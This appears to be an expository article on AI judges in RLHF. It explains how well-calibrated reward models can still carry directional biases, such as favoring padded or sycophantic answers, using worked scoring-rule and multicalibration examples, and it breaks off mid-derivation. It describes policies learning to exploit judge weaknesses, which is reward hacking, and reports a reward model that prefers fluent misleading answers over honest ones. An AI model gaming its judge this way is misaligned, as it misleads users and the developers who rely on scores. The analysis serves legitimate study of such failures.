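# Calibration and directional bias in AI judges: why a well-calibrated judge can still steer a policy the wrong way

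## How a judge's scores train a policy

A judge is any system that scores or compares a language model's answers, when developers use these scores or comparisons to train the model or to select among its answers. A judge is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It has a directional bias when its errors on average favor answers with a particular feature, such as length or agreement with the user. A judge can have either property without the other, and the two affect what a model learns in different ways.

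Developers rely on judges because nobody can write a formula for a good answer and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human comparisons, train a judge to predict them, and then train the language model to score well with that judge. Later methods replace the human comparisons with another language model's judgments or with a program that checks the answer.

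### Policies and judges

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the policy as a probability distribution. Given a prompt, the policy assigns some probability to every possible answer, and the user sees one answer sampled from that distribution. Training changes the probabilities. A policy that has moved toward long answers now gives them more probability on the same prompts.

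A reward model is a judge that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. It is trained on human choices. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early example, had people watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program's behavior and mark which they preferred. For language models, people compare answers instead of clips. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check recent sources. The second answer was preferred. To train a reward model on many such pairs, engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the network until preferred answers tend to get the higher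 number.

A language model can also act as a judge without special training. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a well-known prompt that instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, compare two answers to a user's question, explain itself briefly, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. The prompt also instructs the model to ignore the answers' length and order. Such instructions do not guarantee an impartial verdict, which can change when the same two answers swap places, according to research that *DIAL* (2026) reviews. Developers accept these flaws because AI verdicts cost far less than human ones. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an AI evaluator picks the better of two answers, and these picks replace human choices in training a reward model.

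For some tasks, the judge can be a program called a verifier, which marks a response right or wrong, usually as 1 or 0. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The verifier extracts the final answer from the response and returns 1 if it is 77, regardless of the reasoning before it. For code, the verifier runs the program on test cases. Verifiers need tasks with checkable answers, and they don't measure helpfulness, tone or most of what people mean by quality. Some verifiers are learned, such as an outcome reward model, which trains on answers labeled correct or incorrect and outputs a probability that a new answer is correct.

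### Scores and probabilities

Some of these judges score one answer at a time (pointwise), and others compare two (pairwise). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) draws the same line for language models as judges, which can either pick the better of several outputs or grade each one alone against a rubric or answer key. For reward models, a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two forms. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

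$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give each answer a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent, two points to about 88 percent, and three points to about 95 percent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

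Engineers fit the rewards by making the observed human choices as probable as possible under this formula, which amounts to grading the reward model's forecasts with a scoring rule. The rule penalizes a confident forecast of the wrong winner much more than a hesitant one. The formula only approximates how people choose. It implies that mistakes vanish as the gap in quality grows, but human raters keep making some mistakes however obvious the better answer is. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* adjusts for this.

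The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten points to both rewards changes no probability, so human comparisons cannot determine a reward's absolute level. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so that level can shift independently for every prompt. An answer with a reward of 5 on a cooking question is therefore not necessarily better than one with a reward of 3 on a legal question.

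### Two ways to use a judge

The simplest way to use a judge's scores is best-of-N selection. The policy draws N answers to a prompt, the judge scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy itself doesn't change. Lambert notes that "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which use extra computation on each query. A larger N gives the judge more answers to choose from, and therefore more influence over what the user sees.

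Reinforcement learning builds the judge's verdicts into the policy. The policy generates answers, the judge scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats on fresh answers from the changed policy. Left unchecked, this can carry the policy far from the fluent model it started as, into answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a starting model $\pi_0$, training then tries to maximize

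$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is now than it was at the start. It is zero when nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ is the optimization pressure. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty and pushes the policy harder toward high scores. (Many papers, and Lambert's book, use $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty, which is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ here.) The objective has an exact solution, which gives how much a given difference in reward shifts the policy's behavior.

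In practice the penalty is often small. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes runs with a penalty weight of 0.001 and a divergence that typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically took less than a tenth of a point off the reward. The researchers suspected that they could have done without it. Several later teams trained reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, on verifiers without the penalty. Lambert attributes this change to longer runs and rewards that had become harder to exploit.

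Many recent systems use DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a variant of it, for reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. It makes answers that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose four answers score 3, 2, 2 and 1. The average is 2, so the first answer becomes more probable, the last becomes less probable, and the middle two stay roughly the same. If the judge scored all four answers ten points higher, the update would be the same. The original method also divides by the spread of scores within the group, a step that *Range-GRPO* (2026) omits, following an earlier variant. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the policy learns nothing from comparing them, so many teams remove problems that the starting model always or never solves.

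Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter. GRPO makes this easy to see, but it also holds for other methods. Best-of-N picks the same winner if every candidate gains ten points. In the penalized objective, a bonus given to every answer adds the same amount for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy scores best. A judge can therefore overrate every answer to a hard question by the same amount without harming training, but if it adds that bonus only to the longer answers, training pushes the policy toward longer answers.

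### Calibration and directional bias

A judge is calibrated if, for every probability $p$ that it states, the predicted outcome occurs in a share $p$ of the cases given that probability. For example, of the answers that a calibrated judge rates 70 percent likely to be correct, 70 percent are correct. When it compares pairs of answers, an answer to which it gives a 70 percent chance of winning wins 70 percent of the time. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 is calibrated only if it never errs. A language model that outputs only a letter states no probability, so someone has to obtain one from it before assessing its calibration.

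The definition of calibration also depends on what counts as the outcome. For a learned verifier, the outcome is whether the answer is correct, while for a reward model it is usually which answer a person chose. A reward model's predicted probabilities can match how often people choose each answer even where people choose the worse one. Ground truth is whether an answer is actually good or correct, regardless of how a judge or rater scores it.

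Papers on AI judges also use "calibration" in looser senses, which causes confusion. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), it means removing a bias by estimating how much of a reward comes from an answer's length and subtracting that part. In *DIAL*, "human preference calibration" means fitting AI judges to a limited set of human comparisons. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, "calibration data" means human labels used to estimate and correct a judge's errors. *PRECISE* (2026), on judging search results, describes an ideally calibrated system as one that scores every relevant item close to 1 and every irrelevant item close to 0, which is a description of how well the scores separate the two groups. A judge that gives 0.8 to every correct answer and 0.2 to every incorrect one separates them perfectly but is still miscalibrated, because the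 answers it scores at 0.8 are correct every time.

From here on, calibration means only that confidence matches frequency. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses the word this way. The researchers sorted a reward model's predictions into 30 bins of equal size and replaced each prediction with the share of pairs in its bin in which the first answer had won.

A judge has a directional bias toward a feature if, on the same prompts, it overrates answers with the feature more, on average, than answers without it. Overrating means stating a probability above the true frequency. For example, a judge is biased toward length if it gives the longer of two answers a 65 percent chance of being better, on average, when the longer answer is better only half the time. Errors that affect all kinds of answers equally are not directional bias, however large they are.

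In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish judgment bias from judgment error by cause. Judgment bias occurs when something irrelevant to the task systematically shifts a verdict while the quality of the answers stays fixed. For example, if a user says that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, a judge biased toward sycophancy prefers an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the mistake. Judgment error is a failure of knowledge or reasoning, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36. They tested 18 judges for 12 types of bias and found significant biases both in language models that write out a verdict and in models that return a score. For training, though, the pattern of a judge's errors matters more than their cause. If a judge misses mistakes mostly in long, technical answers, its ignorance favors such answers, which counts as directional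 bias under the definition above. Position bias, the habit of favoring whichever answer comes first, is a judgment bias, but if the order is random it adds noise to training without adding direction, because the policy can't control the order in which the judge reads its answers.

Calibration groups cases by the judge's stated confidence, while directional bias groups them by a feature of the answer. A bias can show up as miscalibration within one of these feature groups. For example, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a judge's favoritism toward models of its own family as overconfidence in those models' answers. Finding the bias this way requires knowing which group to check, and an ordinary calibration check pools them all.

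Developers have used calibration as a reason to trust a judge in training. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared its reward models' accuracy with the Bradley-Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The researchers wrote that because the scores were well calibrated, "we can trust that they faithfully encode the probabilities" of human preference, at least on answers like those in the training data. They also found three comparisons on which a reward model was confidently wrong, and in each it favored a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, which involved a question about US presidential elections, it strongly preferred a fluent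 account with the wrong number of electors to an answer that admitted not knowing. Three cases are thin evidence of a general bias, especially since the worst was written by hand to be misleading. But the errors all leaned the same way, and training pushes a policy toward whatever raises its score, so a directional bias could steer the policy even when the judge is well calibrated overall.

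## What forecasting scores measure, and an error they miss

Meteorologists developed most of the standard tests for stated probabilities, and researchers now apply them to AI judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses the Brier score, the logarithmic score and expected calibration error to compare panels of up to 174 judges. All three use only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, not the features of the answers, so a judge can do well on all three and still favor the wrong kind of answer.

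### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For $N$ forecasts $p_t$ and outcomes $y_t$, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (p_t - y_t)^2.$$

A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain gets a score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, where lower is better. A score of zero requires complete certainty and no mistakes. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day gets 0.25 whatever the weather.

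The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $q$ but announces $p$. Her expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term doesn't depend on her announcement, and the first is zero only if $p = q$, so she does best by announcing what she believes. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would do better to exaggerate. With a belief of 70 percent, her average penalty would be 0.42 if she announced 70 percent and only 0.30 if she announced 100 percent.

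*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) calls a scoring rule proper if stating the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Engineers use the logarithmic score to fit reward models to human choices. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier penalty for one forecast never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If a forecaster gives 60 percent to the wrong winner, the logarithmic penalty is about 0.9, and at 99 percent it is about 4.6.

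Under a proper scoring rule, no forecaster can expect a lower penalty than one who has the same information and states the true probabilities. But when two forecasters are both flawed, the one with the lower penalty may still make the more harmful mistakes.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score combines several qualities of a forecaster's predictions, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated in 1973. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of rain on 40 days and a 20 percent chance on another 60. It rains on 28 of the 40 days (70 percent) and on 12 of the 60 (20 percent). The base rate, the share of all days with rain, is 40 percent.

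Let $n_k$ be the number of times the forecaster states the probability $P_k$, let $f_k$ be the frequency of rain on those days, and let $\bar f$ be the base rate. Murphy's decomposition is

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

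Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so a larger reliability term means worse calibration, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate days with a high chance of rain from days with a low chance, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the climate and is largest where rain falls on half the days.

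In the example, reliability is $0.4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.016$, because only the 90 percent forecast is off. Resolution is $0.4 \times 0.3^2 + 0.6 \times 0.2^2 = 0.060$, and uncertainty is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.240$. The Brier score is therefore $0.016 - 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.196$, which equals the average of the 100 daily penalties.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the three terms by comparing the scores of different forecasts. Replacing each stated probability with the event's observed frequency after that forecast changes 90 percent to 70 percent and leaves 20 percent as it is. This lowers the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.180, and the drop of 0.016 is the reliability term. A forecaster who announces the base rate of 40 percent every day scores 0.240, which is the uncertainty term. The corrected forecasts score 0.060 lower than that, and this difference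 is the resolution term.

Siegert also applied this method to forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score for continuous quantities where lower is again better. After Siegert subtracted a constant warm bias of 0.64 kelvin, the forecasts scored 0.138, and further recalibration improved this only to 0.136. Using the historical distribution of temperatures as the forecast every year scored 0.22, so most of the forecasts' value came from their resolution. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical corrections can in principle always fix reliability but don't improve resolution.

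The person who forecasts a 40 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 40 percent of days. The reliability term is zero, but so is resolution, and nobody can use the forecast to decide which day to carry an umbrella. The miscalibrated forecaster has a better Brier score, 0.196 against 0.240, because their forecasts gain more from resolution than they lose from miscalibration. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to carry information. Similarly, if half of all answers are good, an AI judge that gives every answer a 50 percent chance of being good is perfectly calibrated but gives a policy nothing to learn from.

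### Overall bias and calibration error

The forecaster in the rain example gives an average probability of 48 percent, but it rains on only 40 percent of days, so the forecasts have an overall bias of 8 points. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) calls the absence of such a bias global balance and points out that it is strictly weaker than calibration. The forecaster can achieve global balance by subtracting 8 points from every forecast, which changes the forecasts to 82 and 12 percent and makes their average match the base rate. But it still rains on 70 percent of the days with the higher forecast and 20 percent of the days with the lower one, so the higher forecast is now 12 points too high and the lower one 8 points too low.

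Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the error at each stated probability instead. It is the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by how often each probability occurs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|P_k - f_k|.$$

A correction can improve one measure of calibration and worsen another. The original rain forecasts have an ECE of $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. Subtracting 8 points from every forecast eliminates the overall bias but raises the ECE to 0.096. The same change improves the reliability term, from 0.016 to 0.0096, because that term squares the errors and so gives more weight to the single large one.

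A judge rarely gives the same probability twice, so researchers sort its probabilities into bins and compare averages within each bin. Li uses ten bins of equal width. Errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a judge gives half its answers a 72 percent chance of being good and the other half a 78 percent chance, but 60 percent of the first half are good and 90 percent of the second. Each forecast is off by 12 points. If both fall into one bin, the average forecast and the average frequency are both 75 percent, and the measured ECE is zero. Binning therefore tends to understate calibration error (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022, *Beyond calibration*).

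Many researchers, including Li, also measure confidence in whichever outcome the judge considers more likely, so a 20 percent chance that an answer wins counts as 80 percent confidence that it loses. This can hide an overall bias. For example, a judge of single answers might use only the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, equally often. If 90 percent of the answers at 0.8 are good and 30 percent of those at 0.2 are good, the judge underrates both groups by 10 percentage points. But it predicts the right outcome 90 percent of the time in the first group and 70 percent in the second, so its average accuracy of 80 percent matches its stated confidence. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) confirm in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that this version of calibration is strictly weaker than full calibration, even for yes-or-no outcomes.

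Li mainly relies on the Brier and logarithmic scores, which need no bins, and describes them as direct measures of calibration quality. But they also reward resolution, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. In the rain example, the forecaster who isn't calibrated has the better Brier score.

### The unfocused forecaster

Errors can also cancel across a whole record of forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrate this by simulating an "unfocused" forecaster. For each day in the simulation, a number $\mu$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The day's outcome, such as a temperature, is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. $\mu$ represents everything a forecaster could know that day, so an ideal forecaster gives this second distribution as the forecast.

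The unfocused forecaster also knows $\mu$ but adds an error. They flip a coin, then forecast an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy of it shifted up by 1 for heads or down by 1 for tails. Each forecast's mean is therefore half a unit too high or too low.

The usual test for such forecasts records how much probability the forecaster gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are correct, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts that are too high produce too many small numbers, and forecasts that are too low produce too many large ones. Over 10,000 simulated days, the two patterns offset each other, so the histogram of these numbers was essentially flat. The unfocused forecaster's 50 percent intervals contained the outcome 50.1 percent of the time, and the 90 percent intervals contained it 90.1 percent of the time. The ideal forecaster's figures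 were 51.2 and 90.0 percent.

The cancellation is exact, apart from chance variation in the simulation. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Measured from $\mu$, the forecast after heads gives the range below $x$ a probability of

$$F_{\text{up}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\Phi(x) + \Phi(x-1)].$$

The forecast after tails is the same curve moved down by one unit. If the forecast after heads reaches a probability $p$ at the point $x$, the one after tails reaches it at $x-1$. The outcome falls below these two points with probabilities $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x-1)$. Heads and tails are equally common, so the overall frequency is their average, $F_{\text{up}}(x)$, which equals $p$. Allen, Koh and colleagues use the same example in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) and comment that the result may be unintuitive.

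The error does worsen a proper score. The unfocused forecaster averaged a logarithmic score of 1.53, compared with 1.41 for the ideal forecaster. A third forecaster, who ignored $\mu$ and announced the long-run distribution every day, passed the same histogram test and scored 1.75. But you can't tell from a score of 1.53 that half the forecasts were too high and half too low.

The histogram test pools all the days. A stricter test compares only days with the same forecast, and the unfocused forecaster fails it. When the two halves of the blend are centered on 1 and 2, for example, the forecast averages 1.5, but the outcomes average about 1.18, because a $\mu$ of 1 is much more common than a $\mu$ of 2. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two tests are equivalent, as Resin and colleagues and *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explain. A calibrated judge of right and wrong answers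 therefore can't be an exact copy of the unfocused forecaster. Any hidden errors it has must cancel among answers with the same score.

### A calibrated judge that favors padding

Suppose a policy pads half of its answers to every prompt with filler and leaves the other half plain. A judge gives each answer either a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance of being good, and we know whether each one is actually good. The results for 100 answers are as follows.

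| Judge's score | Padded answers | Good padded answers | Plain answers | Good plain answers | All answers | All good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 50 |

This padding judge is exactly calibrated. Of the 50 answers it scored 0.8, 40 are good (80 percent), and of the 50 it scored 0.2, 10 are good (20 percent). Its ECE is zero, and it has no overall bias, since the average score and the share of good answers are both 0.5.

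The judge nevertheless gives the worse kind of answer a higher average score. Its average is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$ for padded answers and $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$ for plain ones, but only 40 percent of the padded answers are good, compared with 60 percent of the plain ones. The judge therefore overrates padded answers by 0.16 on average and underrates plain answers by the same amount.

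The errors cancel when we add up the residuals, which are the outcomes minus the stated probabilities. The 30 padded answers at 0.8 should include 24 good ones but include only 20, so their residuals add up to −4. The 20 plain answers at 0.8 should include 16 good ones but include 20, so their residuals add up to +4. At 0.2, the padded answers again fall 4 short of the expected number and the plain answers exceed it by 4. Calibration requires only that the residuals at each score add up to zero, however they divide between padded and plain answers.

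No test that uses only scores and outcomes can detect this bias. An even-handed judge of the same kinds of answers could give 0.8 to one third of the padded answers and two thirds of the plain ones, and 0.2 to the rest. In both groups, 80 percent of the answers it scores 0.8 are good, as are 20 percent of those it scores 0.2. Its average scores match the true rates of good answers, 0.40 for padded and 0.60 for plain. Across all answers, both this judge and the padding judge give 0.8 half the time, and the same share of answers is good at each score. The two judges therefore have the same ECE, Brier score (0.16) and accuracy, and differ only in which answers they misjudge.

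Accuracy can't reveal the bias either. If a developer accepts answers scored 0.8 and rejects those scored 0.2, the padding judge is right 80 percent of the time. Knowing which answers are padded wouldn't improve these decisions, because most answers scored 0.8 are good and most scored 0.2 are bad, whether or not they are padded. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a similar example, a classifier that is calibrated and as accurate as possible even though its stated probability is wrong for every individual case.

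### A badly calibrated rival

Another judge might give every padded answer 0.90 and every plain answer 0.95. It is very overconfident, since only 40 percent of the padded answers and 60 percent of the plain ones are good. Its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.425$. Its Brier score is about 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 of a judge that gives every answer a 50 percent chance of being good. But it correctly scores plain answers above padded ones.

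| Measure | Padding judge | Rival judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.425 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Correct decisions when accepting answers above 0.5 | 80% | 50% |
| Correct choices between a padded and a plain answer, if only one is good | 77% | 69% |
| Average score for padded answers (40% good) | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Average score for plain answers (60% good) | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The comparison of pairs assumes that a coin flip settles ties. Even there, the padding judge is right more often than its rival, because it can often distinguish a good answer from a bad one, while the rival detects only padding. But the padding judge's mistakes on such pairs, apart from those caused by coin flips, always favor the padded answer.

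Better calibration wouldn't close the gap in Brier scores. If the rival's scores became 0.40 and 0.60, its reliability term would fall from about 0.19 to zero, but its Brier score would still be 0.24 because its resolution is only 0.01. The padding judge, with a resolution of 0.09, is a much better forecaster by the Brier score. The Brier score fairly measures how much a judge's scores reveal about individual answers, but it doesn't measure whether the judge prefers the right kind of answer.

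The rival is also directionally biased. It overrates padded answers by 0.50 and plain answers by 0.35, so it favors padding by 0.15 relative to the truth. The padding judge overrates padded answers by 0.16 and underrates plain answers by 0.16, so it favors padding by 0.32. Plain answers are truly better by 0.20, so the rival still scores them 0.05 higher on average, while the padding judge scores padded answers 0.12 higher. Training on these average differences pushes the policy away from padding under the rival and toward it under the padding judge.

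A developer who selects judges by forecasting scores would choose the padding judge. Li's study evaluates judges this way on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with 1,865 comparisons. A calibrated combination of all 174 reward models had a logarithmic score of 0.006, and a combination of the five most accurate had 0.013. Li concludes that developers shouldn't discard weak judges for low accuracy alone. That is good advice for estimating how likely each answer is to win, but it doesn't establish that the better-scoring combination treats padded and plain answers alike.

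### Grouping loss

The padding judge's error does make its Brier score worse, and a different decomposition isolates the amount. Let $S$ be the judge's score, $C$ the share of good answers among those with the same score, and $Q$ the true probability that an answer is good, given everything known about it. For an outcome $Y$ of 1 or 0, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

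The calibration term is Murphy's reliability. Grouping loss comes from giving the same score to answers with different true probabilities, and it equals the average variance of the true probability among answers with the same score. The last term is the uncertainty that remains even with all the available information.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate grouping loss with a test that assigns a group of people a 60 percent risk of cancer. The test is calibrated if 60 percent of them have cancer. But the group could consist of one half in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20 percent do, which gives a grouping loss of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits Murphy and Winkler with observing in 1977 that calibration leaves room for such errors. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies this observation to the confidence scores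 of language models, looking for subgroups of answers that have the same score but different error rates.

For the padding judge, suppose that nothing is known about an answer except its score and whether it is padded. At 0.8, the true probabilities are 2/3 for padded answers and 1 for plain ones, and the padded answers make up 60 percent of the group. The variance around 0.8 is

$$0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - 0.8\right)^2 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.8)^2 \approx 0.027.$$

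The variance at a score of 0.2 is the same, so the grouping loss is about 0.027. The calibration term is zero, and the remaining 0.133 of the Brier score is irreducible. A judge that also accounted for padding would replace its two scores with four (2/3 and 0 for padded answers, 1 and 1/3 for plain ones) and lower its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.133.

This figure is a lower bound. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that splitting cases by a feature captures part of the grouping loss but misses any variation within the groups. The 30 padded answers at 0.8 may differ in other ways, such as whether they cite a source. If the text of each answer determines whether it is good, every true probability is 0 or 1, there is no irreducible loss, and the padding judge's entire Brier score of 0.16 is grouping loss. Anyone measuring grouping loss therefore has to choose which features to examine. Perez-Lebel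 and colleagues found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, especially on data unlike the training data.

Grouping loss also doesn't show the direction of a bias, because it squares the errors. Swapping the padded and plain answers in the table would bias the judge against padding by the same amount and leave its grouping loss at 0.027. A larger grouping loss doesn't imply a worse preference. On the same information, the rival's grouping loss is about 0.107, four times as large, because the rival gives one score to all the padded answers and one to all the plain ones. Most of that loss comes from failing to separate good answers from bad ones of the same kind. A proper score adds all these losses together, so the padding judge's bias worsens its score without showing that padding is the cause. Finding the direction requires keeping the signs of the errors and averaging them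 separately for padded and plain answers.

### Multicalibration

A stronger form of calibration requires exactly this separation. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a predictor multicalibrated with respect to a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within every group in the collection. The groups may overlap. For a group $g$ and each probability $v$ that the judge gives, the condition without any tolerance for error is

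$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = v,\; \text{answer in } g) = v.$$

The padding judge fails multicalibration if the collection of groups includes padded answers. Only 67 percent of the padded answers it scores at 0.8 are good, and none of those it scores at 0.2 are. Its ECE is 0.16 in each group, padded and plain, but zero for the two together. Resin and colleagues explain that every ordinary form of calibration uses only the forecast and the outcome, while multicalibration also uses other facts about the case.

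If a judge is multicalibrated for padded and plain answers, its average score must be 0.40 for padded answers and 0.60 for plain ones, because a calibrated group's average score equals its true rate. It therefore can't rank the two groups in the wrong order. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also describe a weaker condition, which requires only that scores be accurate on average within each group. This would be enough to correct the ranking without making each individual score reliable.

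As a single number, multicalibration error has the same limitation as the Brier score. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines it as the largest calibration error of any group, with each error weighted by the group's size. When the groups are padded and plain answers, each half of the total, it is 0.08 for the padding judge and 0.25 for the rival, so the rival still looks worse. Checking multicalibration exposes the bias because it requires each group's error, and the signs of those errors show which group the judge overrates.

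The standard is accuracy within each group, not equal treatment of the groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20 percent chance. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were right for both. The first city's sunny days got a much gloomier forecast than the second's, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Similarly, a judge that gives longer answers higher scores isn't biased toward length if those answers are better by the same amount.

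A multicalibrated judge can still be uninformative within a group. A judge that gives 0.40 to every padded answer and 0.60 to every plain one is perfectly multicalibrated for these groups, but it can't distinguish a good padded answer from a bad one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this problem with bank loans. A bank could assign every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repayment. Those predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would hurt its most creditworthy members. Their remedy is to require calibration on a large collection of groups, including every group that a chosen class of computations, such as small decision trees, can identify from the data.

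Larger collections of groups require more labeled data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error for ordinary calibration and with the inverse cube for multicalibration. Halving the permitted error thus takes about four times as many examples for ordinary calibration and eight times as many for multicalibration. The inverse cube applies when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. For a fixed set of groups, the inverse square still holds, but the total can be large because 20 overlapping groups can divide the answers into more than a million combinations. Checking two groups, such as padded and plain answers, takes little data, and developers can correct a language-model judge for features like these. They first have to include padding in the collection,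 because a judge that is multicalibrated for tone and formatting can still overrate padded answers.

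## How optimization turns judge errors into changed behavior

Reinforcement learning changes a policy in many small steps. Each step depends on an average over the answers the policy currently produces, so we can calculate exactly how a judge's errors affect a single step. The calculation shows why the padding judge, which is calibrated but overrates padded answers, can train a policy to pad.

### The error in a single update

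Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to the answer $y$ on some prompt, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. Let $s(y)$ be the judge's score, between 0 and 1, and let $c(y)$ be the ground truth, which is 1 if the answer is good and 0 if it isn't. The optimizer looks for the gradient of the average score, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises that average fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

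$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[s(y)] = \sum_y s(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ points in the direction that makes the answer $y$ more probable. Each answer pulls the weights in its own direction, with a strength proportional to its score. A developer who knew the ground truth would use $c$ in place of $s$. The difference between the two gradients is

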